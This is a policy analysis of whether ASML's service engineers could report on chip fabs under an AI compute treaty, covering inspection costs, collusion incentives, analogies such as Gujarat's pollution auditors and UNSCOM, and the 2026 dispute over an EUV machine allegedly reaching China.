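Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes the IAEA's success to comparing what states declare with separate information from its own inspectors and other sources, such as news and satellite images. Engineers' reports would strengthen such a system if the engineers described machines they had examined themselves rather than copying the chipmaker's records.

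### What the saving is worth

No lithography inspectorate exists, so the cost of an inspector's day has to be estimated from IAEA figures. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. The agency counted 14,302 days in the field for verification in 2023, the latest year with an exact figure, and the workload has changed little since. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 field checks at more than 1,400 sites, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. Dividing the budget by the field days gives about €31,000 a day, which is far too high because the budget also pays for the agency's work on nuclear safety and science.

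The available figure for safeguards alone is for 2016. Emil Ilgar of the Azerbaijani news agency Trend reported €133.1 million from the regular budget and €29.8 million in extra contributions. Dividing the total by the number of field days in 2023 gives about €11,400 a day. Prices have risen since 2016, so €15,000 a day is a reasonable rough estimate.

Cancelling one field day would save less than €15,000, because much of that money pays for laboratories, instruments and analysts that the inspectorate would still need. The IAEA's 280 or so inspectors averaged about 52 field days each in 2021, so their pay comes to roughly $1,500 to $2,500 per field day. With travel, the inspectorate might save about €3,000 for each day it cancelled. The saving would rise part of the way to €15,000 over several years, as the inspectorate shrank its offices and bought less equipment.

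Suppose the treaty covers 80 fabs, roughly the most that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC have between them, and that two inspectors spend two days at each fab every month. Each visit takes four inspector-days, close to the IAEA's average of 4.6 per check, and the total is 3,840 inspector-days a year. At €15,000 a day, the programme costs about €58 million a year, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine. At the IAEA's pace, it needs about 74 inspectors, enough to fill nearly seven of the IAEA's introductory classes. Reports with r = 0.38 would reduce the number of inspectors by five under the one-machine standard and by 15 under the ten-machine standard.

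The inspectorate would also have to pay for the reporting scheme. The IAEA's efficiency depends heavily on states' own accounting systems, and in one year the agency ran over 20 training events for the people who oversee and run them. Every assumption in this table is illustrative, although the price of a reporting kit is close to the average of about €4,700 per item of equipment the IAEA owns.

| New cost | Assumption | Cost per year |
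|---|---|---|
| Training | Ten engineers per fab, one day a year, at €1,000 a day | €0.8 million |
| Payment to the vendor | Half an engineer's day for each of 960 monthly reports | €0.5 million |
| Liaison | Eight inspectorate staff at €150,000 each | €1.2 million |
| Equipment | One €5,000 kit per fab, replaced every five years | €0.1 million |
| Liability cover | €10,000 per fab, in case a reporting engineer damages a machine or leaks a secret | €0.8 million |
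| Repeat checks | Inspectors redo 5 per cent of the reports, at two inspector-days each | €0.3 million or €1.4 million |

The repeat checks cost €0.3 million if an inspector's day costs €3,000 and €1.4 million if it costs €15,000, which brings the whole scheme to about €3.6 million or €4.8 million a year. The next table compares these totals with what the reports would save. Its last column shows how likely engineers would have to be to report a violation they noticed for the scheme to pay for itself, with the probability of presence held at 0.95 and of noticing at 0.8.

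| Standard | Cost of an inspector's day | Saved per year | Scheme's cost per year | Chance of reporting needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing machine | €3,000 | €0.8 million | €3.6 million | 97% |
| One missing machine | €15,000 | €3.9 million | €4.8 million | 56% |
| Ten missing machines | €3,000 | €2.4 million | €3.6 million | 68% |
| Ten missing machines | €15,000 | €12.0 million | €4.8 million | 23% |

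With a 50 per cent chance that engineers report, the scheme loses money in three of the four cases. It saves money only if the treaty tolerates the loss of a few machines and the inspectorate can shrink as visits are cancelled. Different assumptions could reverse some of these results. For example, a vendor might report without payment to keep its export licences, or a chipmaker might insist on much more liability cover. But even the best case saves only €7 million a year after costs, a small sum for governments negotiating over machines worth around $200 million each. If the treaty had to catch a single missing machine and each cancelled day saved only €3,000, the scheme would break even only if engineers reported nearly every violation they noticed.

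## Would engineers report a customer their employer depends on?

Any estimate of how likely service engineers are to report what they notice is still a guess. But ASML's accounts show what the company would risk if they did, and economists have studied other monitors who earn their living from the firms they watch.

### What ASML earns from its customers

In 2025 ASML earned €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrading machines already in fabs. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, that was a quarter of its €32.7 billion in sales and 26 per cent more than the year before. Europa Press' *ASML gana un 57% más hasta septiembre* (2026) put revenue from the same business at €8.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Both service figures include upgrades, so repairs alone bring in less.

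ASML earns more from servicing when customers use their machines more, and it gives this as one reason its service income grew in 2025. A chipmaker that secretly ran extra wafers would therefore probably pay ASML more than an honest one. It could also take servicing work away from ASML, which warns investors that customers may do more of it themselves or hire other firms.

ASML depends on a few customers. The largest accounted for 23.9 per cent of its sales in 2025, up from 16.6 per cent in 2024, and the two largest together accounted for 38 per cent. Sales to Taiwan made up 25.5 per cent, so the largest customer is probably TSMC.

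China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2025, down from 36.1 per cent in 2024, according to the company's annual report. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives 33 per cent of total revenue, but Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* makes clear that this is China's share of machine sales alone. Together, these percentages imply that ASML sold about €9.5 billion of goods and services in China, of which about €8.1 billion was machines. That leaves roughly €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades, or 17 per cent of ASML's service income worldwide.

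But ASML has more than €1.4 billion at risk in China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing there could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, according to IO+. Servicing and upgrades in China bring in only about 4 per cent of revenue, so Dassen was probably also counting the new machines that Chinese chipmakers wouldn't buy if nobody could maintain them. A quarrel over engineers' reports could cost ASML machine sales in the same way. The exposure is shrinking, since ASML still expected China to provide only about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

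At present, ASML's customers probably need it more than it needs any one of them. The company can't meet the demand it expects in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A chipmaker that cancelled an EUV order in protest at an engineer's report would have nowhere else to buy the machine, and a rival would take its place in the queue.

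That advantage may not last as long as a treaty would. ASML tells investors that its industry has always been cyclical, and a treaty that limited AI chips would reduce demand for EUV machines, because AI drove much of the growth in their sales. In a slump, ASML would have more reason to keep each customer happy.

### What a report could cost the engineer

An engineer who reported a violation would have to keep working with the customer afterward. Edison Alameda, the EUV engineer in Arizona, sees himself as an advocate for the customers who use the machines. According to ASML, he finds it most rewarding to get a machine running again and earn the customer's recognition. He also says the job depends on trust.

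His managers also have reasons to want the customer satisfied. ASML's *Remuneration report* shows that the company bases top managers' annual bonuses partly on "Customer Orientation", and its *2025 Annual Report* lists a customer satisfaction score of 88 per cent among the year's highlights. ASML may reward service engineers differently, but a manager with such a bonus would have little reason to welcome an engineer's report about a customer.

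ASML says that people with the right expertise are hard to find and that it invests heavily in training them, so it would not dismiss an engineer lightly. But the same specialisation limits where a dismissed engineer could go, since the obvious employers are chipmakers, including the one the engineer reported. ASML could also punish an engineer quietly, with a transfer or a missed promotion, and the engineer would struggle to prove why.

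In ASML's latest engagement survey, fewer employees than before agreed that they could be themselves and speak their mind. This is not encouraging, but it is weak evidence, because the question was part of an index on inclusion and doesn't measure willingness to report a customer.

### The price of silence

Economists analyse this as a collusion problem. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) describes a principal who employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the agent, and can hide it but not forge it. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent will offer the supervisor a share of that money to hide it.

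The principal can prevent the deal, but only at a cost, by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as silence or by reducing what the agent stands to lose from the report. Tirole assumes that the supervisor and the agent can make a secret agreement and trust each other to keep it. That is more plausible for an engineer and a fab manager than it may seem, because the chipmaker wouldn't need to pay a cash bribe. It could order an upgrade or keep buying from the vendor.

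Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée add a second monitor in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). An internal auditor is cheap but may collude, while an external auditor costs more and does not. The principal can rely on the internal auditor if it sends the external auditor at random, often enough, and punishes the internal auditor for hiding evidence. The weaker the punishment, the more often the principal has to send the external auditor, until the internal auditor is no longer worth having.

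In a chip treaty the vendor would be the cheap auditor and the inspectorate the independent one. A simplified version of the argument needs four quantities. As in the detection formula, q is the chance that an inspection exposes the violation. Let G be what the vendor gains by staying silent, including the business it keeps, P the penalty it pays if an inspection exposes the violation, and w any reward for reporting. The vendor does better by reporting when

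w + qP > G

Without a reward, q must be greater than G/P. The table shows this threshold, assuming that reporting a customer would cost ASML a year's sales to that customer.

| Customer's yearly purchases | Penalty for hiding a violation | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| €7.8 billion (ASML's largest customer) | €1 billion fine | No chance is high enough |
| €7.8 billion | €32.7 billion (a year of ASML's total sales) | 24% |
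| €0.5 billion | €1 billion fine | 50% |
| €0.5 billion | €32.7 billion | 2% |

ASML already has a reason to fear something like the larger penalty, because it depends on export licences and doesn't control who gets them. It requires every employee to follow policies meant to prevent unauthorised transactions. If governments treated hidden treaty violations as they treat illegal exports, ASML would have a strong interest in making its engineers report any they found.

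However, governments probably wouldn't go through with a ban on ASML's sales. Every maker of the most advanced chips needs ASML's machines, so a ban would punish the honest chipmakers along with the guilty one. A fine is a more believable threat, but the table suggests that an ordinary fine wouldn't outweigh the loss of a large customer.

The inequality also limits how far an inspectorate could cut its own visits. Suppose it expected engineers to catch 80 per cent of violations and reduced q to 0.5, as the detection formula would allow. The vendor's expected penalty would also fall, and the vendor would do better to keep quiet unless P was more than twice G. Inspectors' visits encourage honest reporting as well as catching violations, but the detection formula counts only the violations they catch.

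Penalizing ASML only for violations its engineers knew about could also backfire, because the company would be safer if they noticed less and wrote less down. A reward for reporting could lead to too many reports, since engineers might send in doubtful cases and each false alarm would require a visit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes monitors honest when they depend on those they monitor comes from a field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

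Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. They did this under rules that looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for no more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

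The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a different system in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

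Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, while the colleges' readings did not cluster there. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely passed 29 per cent of readings.

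Under the new system false passes fell by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from the choice of better auditors. This is mildly reassuring about service engineers. The auditors were largely impartial once their incentives changed, although some psychologists have argued that auditors who become deeply involved with a client cannot be.

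Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the highest readings narrows it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Factories had reason to care about an honest report, since the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

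Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, though they didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because repeat checks alone would do little while an auditor could still win work through a reputation for leniency, and factories could undo the effect of higher pay with side payments if nobody checked.

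The audit figures give a rough measure of auditors' honesty. Under the old system, about 44 per cent of readings were actually over the limit and auditors reported about 16 per cent as over, or about a third of the violations. Under the new system they reported about 86 per cent of violations. If service engineers reported what they noticed at those two rates, the detection formula would give savings of 4 and 21 per cent when inspectors must catch a single missing machine. On the earlier cost estimates, the scheme would break even in one of the four cases at the lower rate and in three at the higher.

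An inspectorate could copy only some of the measures that produced the higher rate. Random assignment has no real equivalent, because an EUV machine needs ASML's engineers, who all have the same employer. A central fund could pay for the reports, but ASML would still earn its €8.2 billion from the customers. Repeat checks would transfer best, at least for confirming a machine's identity and location, but inspectors who arrived ten days later couldn't check an engineer's report that a machine had been idle.

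The auditors in Gujarat also had to submit a number, which could be checked against the truth. A service engineer who isn't paid to audit might say nothing. For repeat checks to work, the treaty would have to require engineers to make a definite statement even when they had seen nothing wrong.

The size of the customer may also matter. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. If vendors behave the same way, ASML's reports would be least reliable about its biggest customers, which probably own many of the machines an inspectorate would most want to check.

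### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

The auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms. Boeing is a closer parallel because some of its own staff act for an outside authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify on its behalf that a design meets safety rules, though Boeing still pays them.

In 2016, while Boeing was seeking approval for its 737 MAX airliner, it surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. After two of the aircraft had crashed and killed 346 people, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) published the figures in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The committee also described several cases in which employees acting for the FAA had failed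 to pass on important safety information. In 2021 the US transportation department's inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangement did not ensure that these employees were independent enough.

Congress had tightened the system in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and forbidding a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with them. Boeing also reorganised how it manages the group. An expert panel reported to the FAA in February 2024 that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect these employees' pay and furlough ranking.

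A survey of perceived pressure doesn't measure how many problems employees concealed, so the 39 per cent can't serve as a reporting rate. Boeing's employees were also judging their employer's aircraft, and a bad finding could delay its sale. A service engineer would report on a customer's conduct after ASML had already sold the machine, so ASML's loss would be less direct.

In other respects the service engineer would be worse placed than Boeing's employees, who had formal authority from the regulator and did certification as part of their job. The engineer would have no such authority or duty unless the treaty provided it. The panel's point that the employer still decided who got a rise, even after a change in the law, applies to both.

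### Leniency in vehicle emissions tests

Garages that test cars' exhaust emissions also have customers who can take their business elsewhere. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The rules restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could compete.

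The study was observational, so areas with many garages may have differed in other ways that affected the results. Its explanation still fits the experiment in Gujarat, where factories could choose a lenient auditor until researchers assigned one. Garages have more reason to be lenient than ASML would, since drivers pay them for the test itself. A chipmaker pays ASML for a working machine and would get it whatever the engineer reported.

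Chipmakers have no alternative to ASML for EUV machines, so ASML's engineers could file an unwelcome report without losing the maintenance work to another company. But chipmakers can find others to maintain their immersion machines. If ASML had to report and a local service company didn't, a chipmaker with something to hide would have a reason to switch. ASML could then keep the customer only by reporting less, and if it lost the customer, its engineers would no longer be in the fab.

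## Would governments trust a foreign vendor's word?

Even if ASML passed on everything its engineers noticed, the governments in the treaty would still need to trust the company. In 2026 American officials suspected that an EUV machine had reached China, and they remained unconvinced by ASML's records to the contrary.

### The dispute over an EUV machine

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised the suspicion with ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings, including one in April. Some in Congress already distrusted the company. On 20 April John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to the secretary of state that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). He wanted the administration to curb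 such sales.

TechSpot reports that after the April meeting, ASML responded with a document for American officials titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China." The company based its claim on its count of the machines, its telemetry and the difficulty of moving a machine without its help.

The officials were not satisfied. When Bloomberg made the dispute public on 18 June, several said anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith. They said it had exported EUV-related equipment to China, and they claimed to have evidence of shipments that included specialised transport equipment. They declined to show this evidence because it was sensitive, and they did not claim to have proof that a whole machine was working in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) adds that the commerce department did not answer Bloomberg's questions about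 proof, and that Washington had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or anything "specially designed" for one. The Dutch foreign ministry said the Netherlands enforces its export restrictions "very strictly", according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026). Days later the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, made the same case in Washington. Omroep Brabant's *Minister hekelt bemoeienis Amerika over export ASML* reports that he also objected to American plans to impose controls on the Netherlands and argued that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction.

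Sjoerdsma told The Economist on 2 July, for *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, that his government was not investigating the allegation but would if there were something to investigate. People briefed by American officials told the magazine that the claim was "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China. Some thought components could have, and others suspected Washington was really worried about the older DUV machines.

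Some European officials and executives also had doubts about the accuser, fearing that the Trump administration wanted to push ASML to move more of its business to America. Sjoerdsma complained that Washington was asking its allies to restrict old DUV machines while it let Nvidia sell China AI chips that only the latest EUV machines can print.

By the autumn the argument had moved to the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales and servicing of DUV machines in China. In November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate to it, according to *Kabinet over Match Act* (Metronieuws.nl, 2026). *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reported on 3 December that the lower house was writing directly to the US Congress, which is unusual for a parliament. More than seven months after the April meeting, no public evidence had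 emerged for the claim about the EUV machine.

### What ASML's records could prove

ASML told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 EUV machines it had produced, according to The Economist. That is fairly easy to believe for the 314 in use, because different ASML teams routinely create records of each machine's deliveries, installation, spare parts, remote diagnosis and invoices. Somebody would have to fake all of these records month after month to hide a loss.

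ASML probably has much less evidence about the 26 decommissioned machines. They need no repairs and presumably send no telemetry, so ASML has only whatever it recorded when they left service. A retired machine might be almost as useful as a working one to someone who wanted parts to study.

The company's denial about components is also narrower than it sounds, because "specially designed" is an export-law term that wouldn't normally cover a part that also fits DUV machines. The American officials complained more loosely of equipment related to EUV, so both sides could be describing the same shipment accurately. ASML's records also wouldn't show what its suppliers sold to other buyers, and experts told The Economist that such sales are one way components could have reached China.

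ASML's records can't rule out an EUV machine that ASML didn't make. Former ASML engineers in China reportedly completed a prototype in early 2025 and were testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, but it had not yet produced a working chip. If an American intelligence report mentioned an EUV machine in China, the machine may have been this prototype, but that is a guess.

The bigger difficulty is that ASML would probably have issued the same denial if a machine had gone missing, either to protect itself or because it didn't know. Suppose an official thought there was a 5 per cent chance that one of ASML's machines was in China, and believed that ASML would deny it 95 per cent of the time even if it were true. By Bayes' rule, the denial should lower the official's estimate only to 4.8 per cent. If fear of losing its export licences meant that ASML would deny it only half the time,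 the estimate would fall to 2.6 per cent. If an independent inspector who would notice a missing machine 95 per cent of the time went to see every machine and found none missing, it would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

Several governments could have made such a check. The Dutch authorities license ASML's exports and could ask for its shipping and service records, but the American officials who thought the Dutch too lenient might not have accepted the result. The United States could have inspected the machines on its own soil and asked Taiwan, South Korea and other allies to inspect theirs.

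An auditor could also have asked Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, how many sets it had delivered. If the total was higher than the number of machines on ASML's list plus its spare sets, a machine might be missing from the list, which is the one error an auditor could never find from ASML's own records.

A complete stock-check would have been cheap, at roughly €1.8 million, or about a hundredth of the price of one machine. This assumes that the 314 machines stand at 30 sites, that two inspectors spend two days at each, and that each inspector-day costs €15,000, the earlier rough estimate. The inspectors would also have to look at the remains of the retired machines.

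No government announced such a check. Even a willing auditor wouldn't have known which machine, shipment or year to examine, because the Americans kept their evidence secret.

### Suspicion from the other side

A Chinese chipmaker might worry that ASML tells Washington too much. A Dutch book about the company, published in November 2025, claims that ASML offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China.

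In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf factually incorrect and "significantly misleading". It adds that it told the authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate, and that it reserved the right to take further action.

Outsiders have little to help them choose between the two accounts. ASML published its denial under its own name, and the denial covers offers to any government. But ASML would have strong reasons to deny such an offer whether or not it had made one, because an admission would endanger its business in China. American officials discounted its denial about the EUV machine, and by the same logic a Chinese official would discount this one.

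A fab manager in China might reasonably restrict ASML's engineers even if the claim were much more likely to be false than true. The engineers can see which machines the fab has and, with access to the logs, how heavily it uses them. If the claim is false, keeping them out means losing some repairs, but if it is true, letting them in could help American officials decide which fabs to put on a list for tighter controls.

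ASML's defence in the EUV dispute could add to the same worry. To convince American officials that no machine was missing, the company told them how closely it can monitor its customers' machines and said it knew where each one was. A Chinese fab that owns immersion machines might wonder how much of this monitoring applies to its own machines and who else hears about it.

A treaty that required engineers to report would replace the alleged secret offer with an open duty. This might help, because the chipmaker would know what the engineers had to report and to whom. However, an engineer allowed to report to an inspectorate could also report to somebody else, and the chipmaker would find this hard to detect.

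Beijing has also quarrelled with the Dutch government. In September 2025 The Hague took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, to stop it moving operations to China. China blocked Nexperia's exports, which severely disrupted carmakers in Europe and Japan. But according to Metronieuws.nl, Sjoerdsma's impression from talks with Chinese ministers was that Beijing would not retaliate against the Netherlands if the MATCH Act passed, because it understood that the decision was Washington's.

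### The vendor's nationality and the engineer's

An inspectorate would answer to all its member states, but a vendor has a home government that can tell it what to do. If the Dutch or Japanese government forbade its companies to service a country's machines, the engineers' reports would stop as well.

The United States also claims authority over ASML under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers foreign products that depend on American technology. The MATCH Act would use the rule against reluctant allies. Sjoerdsma said in November that the Netherlands would not accept this, and he wanted the EU to quickly examine how it could protect itself.

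China, meanwhile, adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML could then have to break one country's law to obey another's. A treaty that relied on ASML's engineers in China would need the Netherlands, the United States and China all to exempt treaty work from their rules, and any of the three could end the arrangement by withdrawing its exemption.

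The engineer's own nationality also matters. American limits on work at advanced Chinese fabs apply to "US persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. When Washington introduced the limits in October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A treaty could therefore lose some of its observers while their Dutch colleagues stayed.

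Engineers hired locally are easier to place because they speak the language and need no visa, but the host government can also pressure them more easily. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so other governments would wonder whether a Chinese engineer could safely report a Chinese fab. Employing nationals of the vendor's home country doesn't fully solve the problem. The Economist cites A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who stole blueprints from a Dutch laboratory in the 1970s and used them to launch his country's nuclear-weapons programme. Any engineer with access, whatever their nationality, could do something similar.

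The table sets out the problem for a fab in China. The doubts in the last column are inferences from the disputes above.

| Who reports on the fab | Governments with power over the person or the employer | Who would be most likely to doubt the report |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch engineer from ASML | Netherlands, and the United States through its technology controls | China |
| American engineer from ASML | United States and Netherlands | China |
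| Chinese engineer hired by ASML | China, Netherlands and United States | United States and its allies |
| Japanese engineer from Nikon | Japan, and perhaps the United States | China |
| Engineer from a Chinese vendor | China | United States and its allies |
| Inspector employed by the inspectorate | China could refuse entry | Any state that distrusts the inspectorate |

China would have to rely on a Western company to report a breach by the United States or one of its partners at a fab in Arizona or Taiwan. ASML says that every EUV machine it has made is outside China, so this would be true of all of them. China has little reason to accept ASML's word, and would probably insist on its own inspectors or those of an international body.

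### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations has already tried inspecting with borrowed staff. In 1991 the Security Council created UNSCOM to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them. UNSCOM gained specialists quickly and cheaply, which is also the attraction of using service engineers, but many of its inspectors depended for their careers on governments with their own interests in Iraq.

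Iraq repeatedly accused UNSCOM of spying, and in October 1997 it ordered the American inspectors to leave. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the accusation was partly true. The *Washington Post*'s account that March is the closest parallel to the case of service engineers. UNSCOM had installed cameras at Iraqi sites, with relay stations to pass on their pictures. According to the *Post*, the American technicians who installed and maintained this system were intelligence operatives, and they had hidden antennas in the relay stations to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM reportedly didn't know.

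By then the inspectors had already left Iraq, just before American and British air strikes in December 1998. UNSCOM never went back.

In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM, its weapons inspection body for Iraq, with UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraq's oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give any in return. UNMOVIC also trained outside experts who kept their ordinary jobs until it needed them.

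UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. The new employment contracts had little to do with Iraq admitting the inspectors, since the United States was threatening to invade. The contracts also did little to satisfy the United States, which invaded in March 2003 even though the inspectors had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Changing who employs the inspectors may reassure the state under inspection, but it doesn't oblige other governments to accept what they find.

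Service engineers would be in much the same position as UNSCOM's borrowed staff, because ASML would pay them and several governments could put pressure on ASML. An inspectorate could copy UNMOVIC and hire them on its own contracts for a year or two, but they would still expect to return to ASML. The inspectorate would also lose the saving that comes from using people who are already in the fab to do another job.

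### A state's right to refuse an inspector

The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but under its model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it must obtain a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. The state can object when the agency proposes someone or at any later time, and the agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its Board of Governors, which considers what action to take.

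States do use their power to reject inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in the country. The agency protested but had to carry on with the others.

A chip treaty would probably need to let governments refuse individual inspectors, as the IAEA does, and that rule would be harder to operate with vendors' engineers. The IAEA's inspectors come from many countries, so it can usually find a replacement. If China refused ASML's Dutch and American engineers, the company could offer some from South Korea, Taiwan or elsewhere, but Beijing might object to many of them as well. It could keep refusing until most of the remaining candidates were Chinese citizens, whose reports other governments would be least likely to believe. If the treaty allowed no refusals, Beijing might not sign.

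A state could also remove an engineer without objecting formally. It could deny a visa, or the chipmaker could ask ASML to send someone else, as customers presumably already do when they don't get on with an engineer. The inspectorate would struggle to tell whether the reason was personal or political.

The agreement also bars the IAEA from passing what it learns in a state to any other state, apart from specific information that its Board needs. ASML has no comparable duty to the governments that host its machines, and in 2026 it gave Washington an account of its entire EUV fleet to defend itself. A treaty would have to bind the vendor to similar secrecy. ASML would then have trouble defending itself against an accusation like Lutnick's, unless the inspectorate answered on its behalf.

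The IAEA also has a procedure for accusations. If its Board finds that the agency can't verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, the Board can take the matter further, but it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. A state can ask the Board to consider any question about how to interpret or apply the agreement. It can also take many kinds of dispute to arbitrators, though not the Board's finding itself. ASML had no such forum in 2026. It repeatedly asked the American government for the evidence against it and had received none by July.

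## Would chipmakers accept service engineers who report on them?

Chipmakers decide who enters their cleanrooms and for how long. The scheme would fail if they stopped calling in ASML's engineers, even if ASML reported honestly and governments believed it. Chipmakers already have reasons to be wary of the people who service their machines.

### What a chipmaker wants to hide

Lithography settings, such as how much light each layer receives, partly explain why some chipmakers have fewer defects than others. A machine's logs show how busy the fab is. ASML also hears about expansion plans early, because customers have to order machines long before they can fill a new building. All of this would be useful to a chipmaker's rivals, who also buy from ASML.

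In 2010, South Korean prosecutors indicted 18 people, including staff of the American chip equipment maker Applied Materials, over the alleged leak of Samsung's secrets (Olsen 2010, *SKorean, US firms embroiled in chip espionage case*). According to Tech Wire Asia's fuller copy of the story, prosecutors said that Applied Materials' Korean unit had gained access to Samsung's "core technology" by installing and maintaining machines, and that the technology had then reached Samsung's rival Hynix. These were only charges, but they describe what a fab manager would fear from a service engineer. Samsung kept buying from Applied Materials afterwards, presumably because it needed the machines.

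Other cases involved suppliers but not, as far as is known, their repair work. Asia Business Daily's *17 Associates of Partner Companies Indicted for Illegally Transferring Semiconductor Technology* describes a supplier that allegedly leaked SK Hynix's (formerly Hynix) process for making better memory chips to a Chinese competitor. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwan unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, and obtained TSMC's secrets between 2023 and 2025. He was in charge of selling machines, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Worker at Tokyo Electron Taiwan Unit Guilty of Info Theft* (2026).

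### How vendors handle customers' data

ASML sends machine data out of fabs through secureWISE, a commercial remote-connection system it has used since 2005. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), a talk by an ASML engineer, lists encryption, a firewall and access control among the system's requirements. ASML can use secureWISE to download files, on request or on a schedule, and to monitor a machine's performance automatically. Its staff can also view a machine's screen remotely, but they need the operator's approval to take control.

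The chipmaker therefore has some say over what data leaves the fab, although chipmakers rarely disclose how much they share. The amount of data from the machines has tripled in ten years, and Gerhardt expects ASML to need more of it. Encryption protects the data from outsiders on its way to ASML, but after that the chipmaker depends on ASML's internal rules to protect it.

ASML tells investors in its *Strategic report* that it relies on employees to give access only to people who need it. It also admits that insiders' mistakes and misconduct have led to unauthorised access and data breaches. In 2023 it disclosed that a former employee had taken technical information, according to Bloomberg's *How ASML's big bet on China turned into headaches over data thefts*. The thefts Bloomberg describes were of ASML's own technology, so they aren't evidence that customers' secrets leaked, but they show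 that the company can't always protect its files from its staff.

Service contracts are generally private, so outsiders can judge their confidentiality terms only by how ASML behaves. In October 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur asked ASML whether five Chinese companies were customers. ASML refused to answer in November, saying that it never shares information about other companies or customers, according to correspondence published by Nieuwsuur (2025). A few months later it gave American officials its count of EUV machines. The reported figures were totals for the whole fleet, so ASML could argue that it had kept its promise of confidentiality. A treaty report about one machine in one fab would clearly break that promise, so ASML would have to rewrite its terms with every customer.

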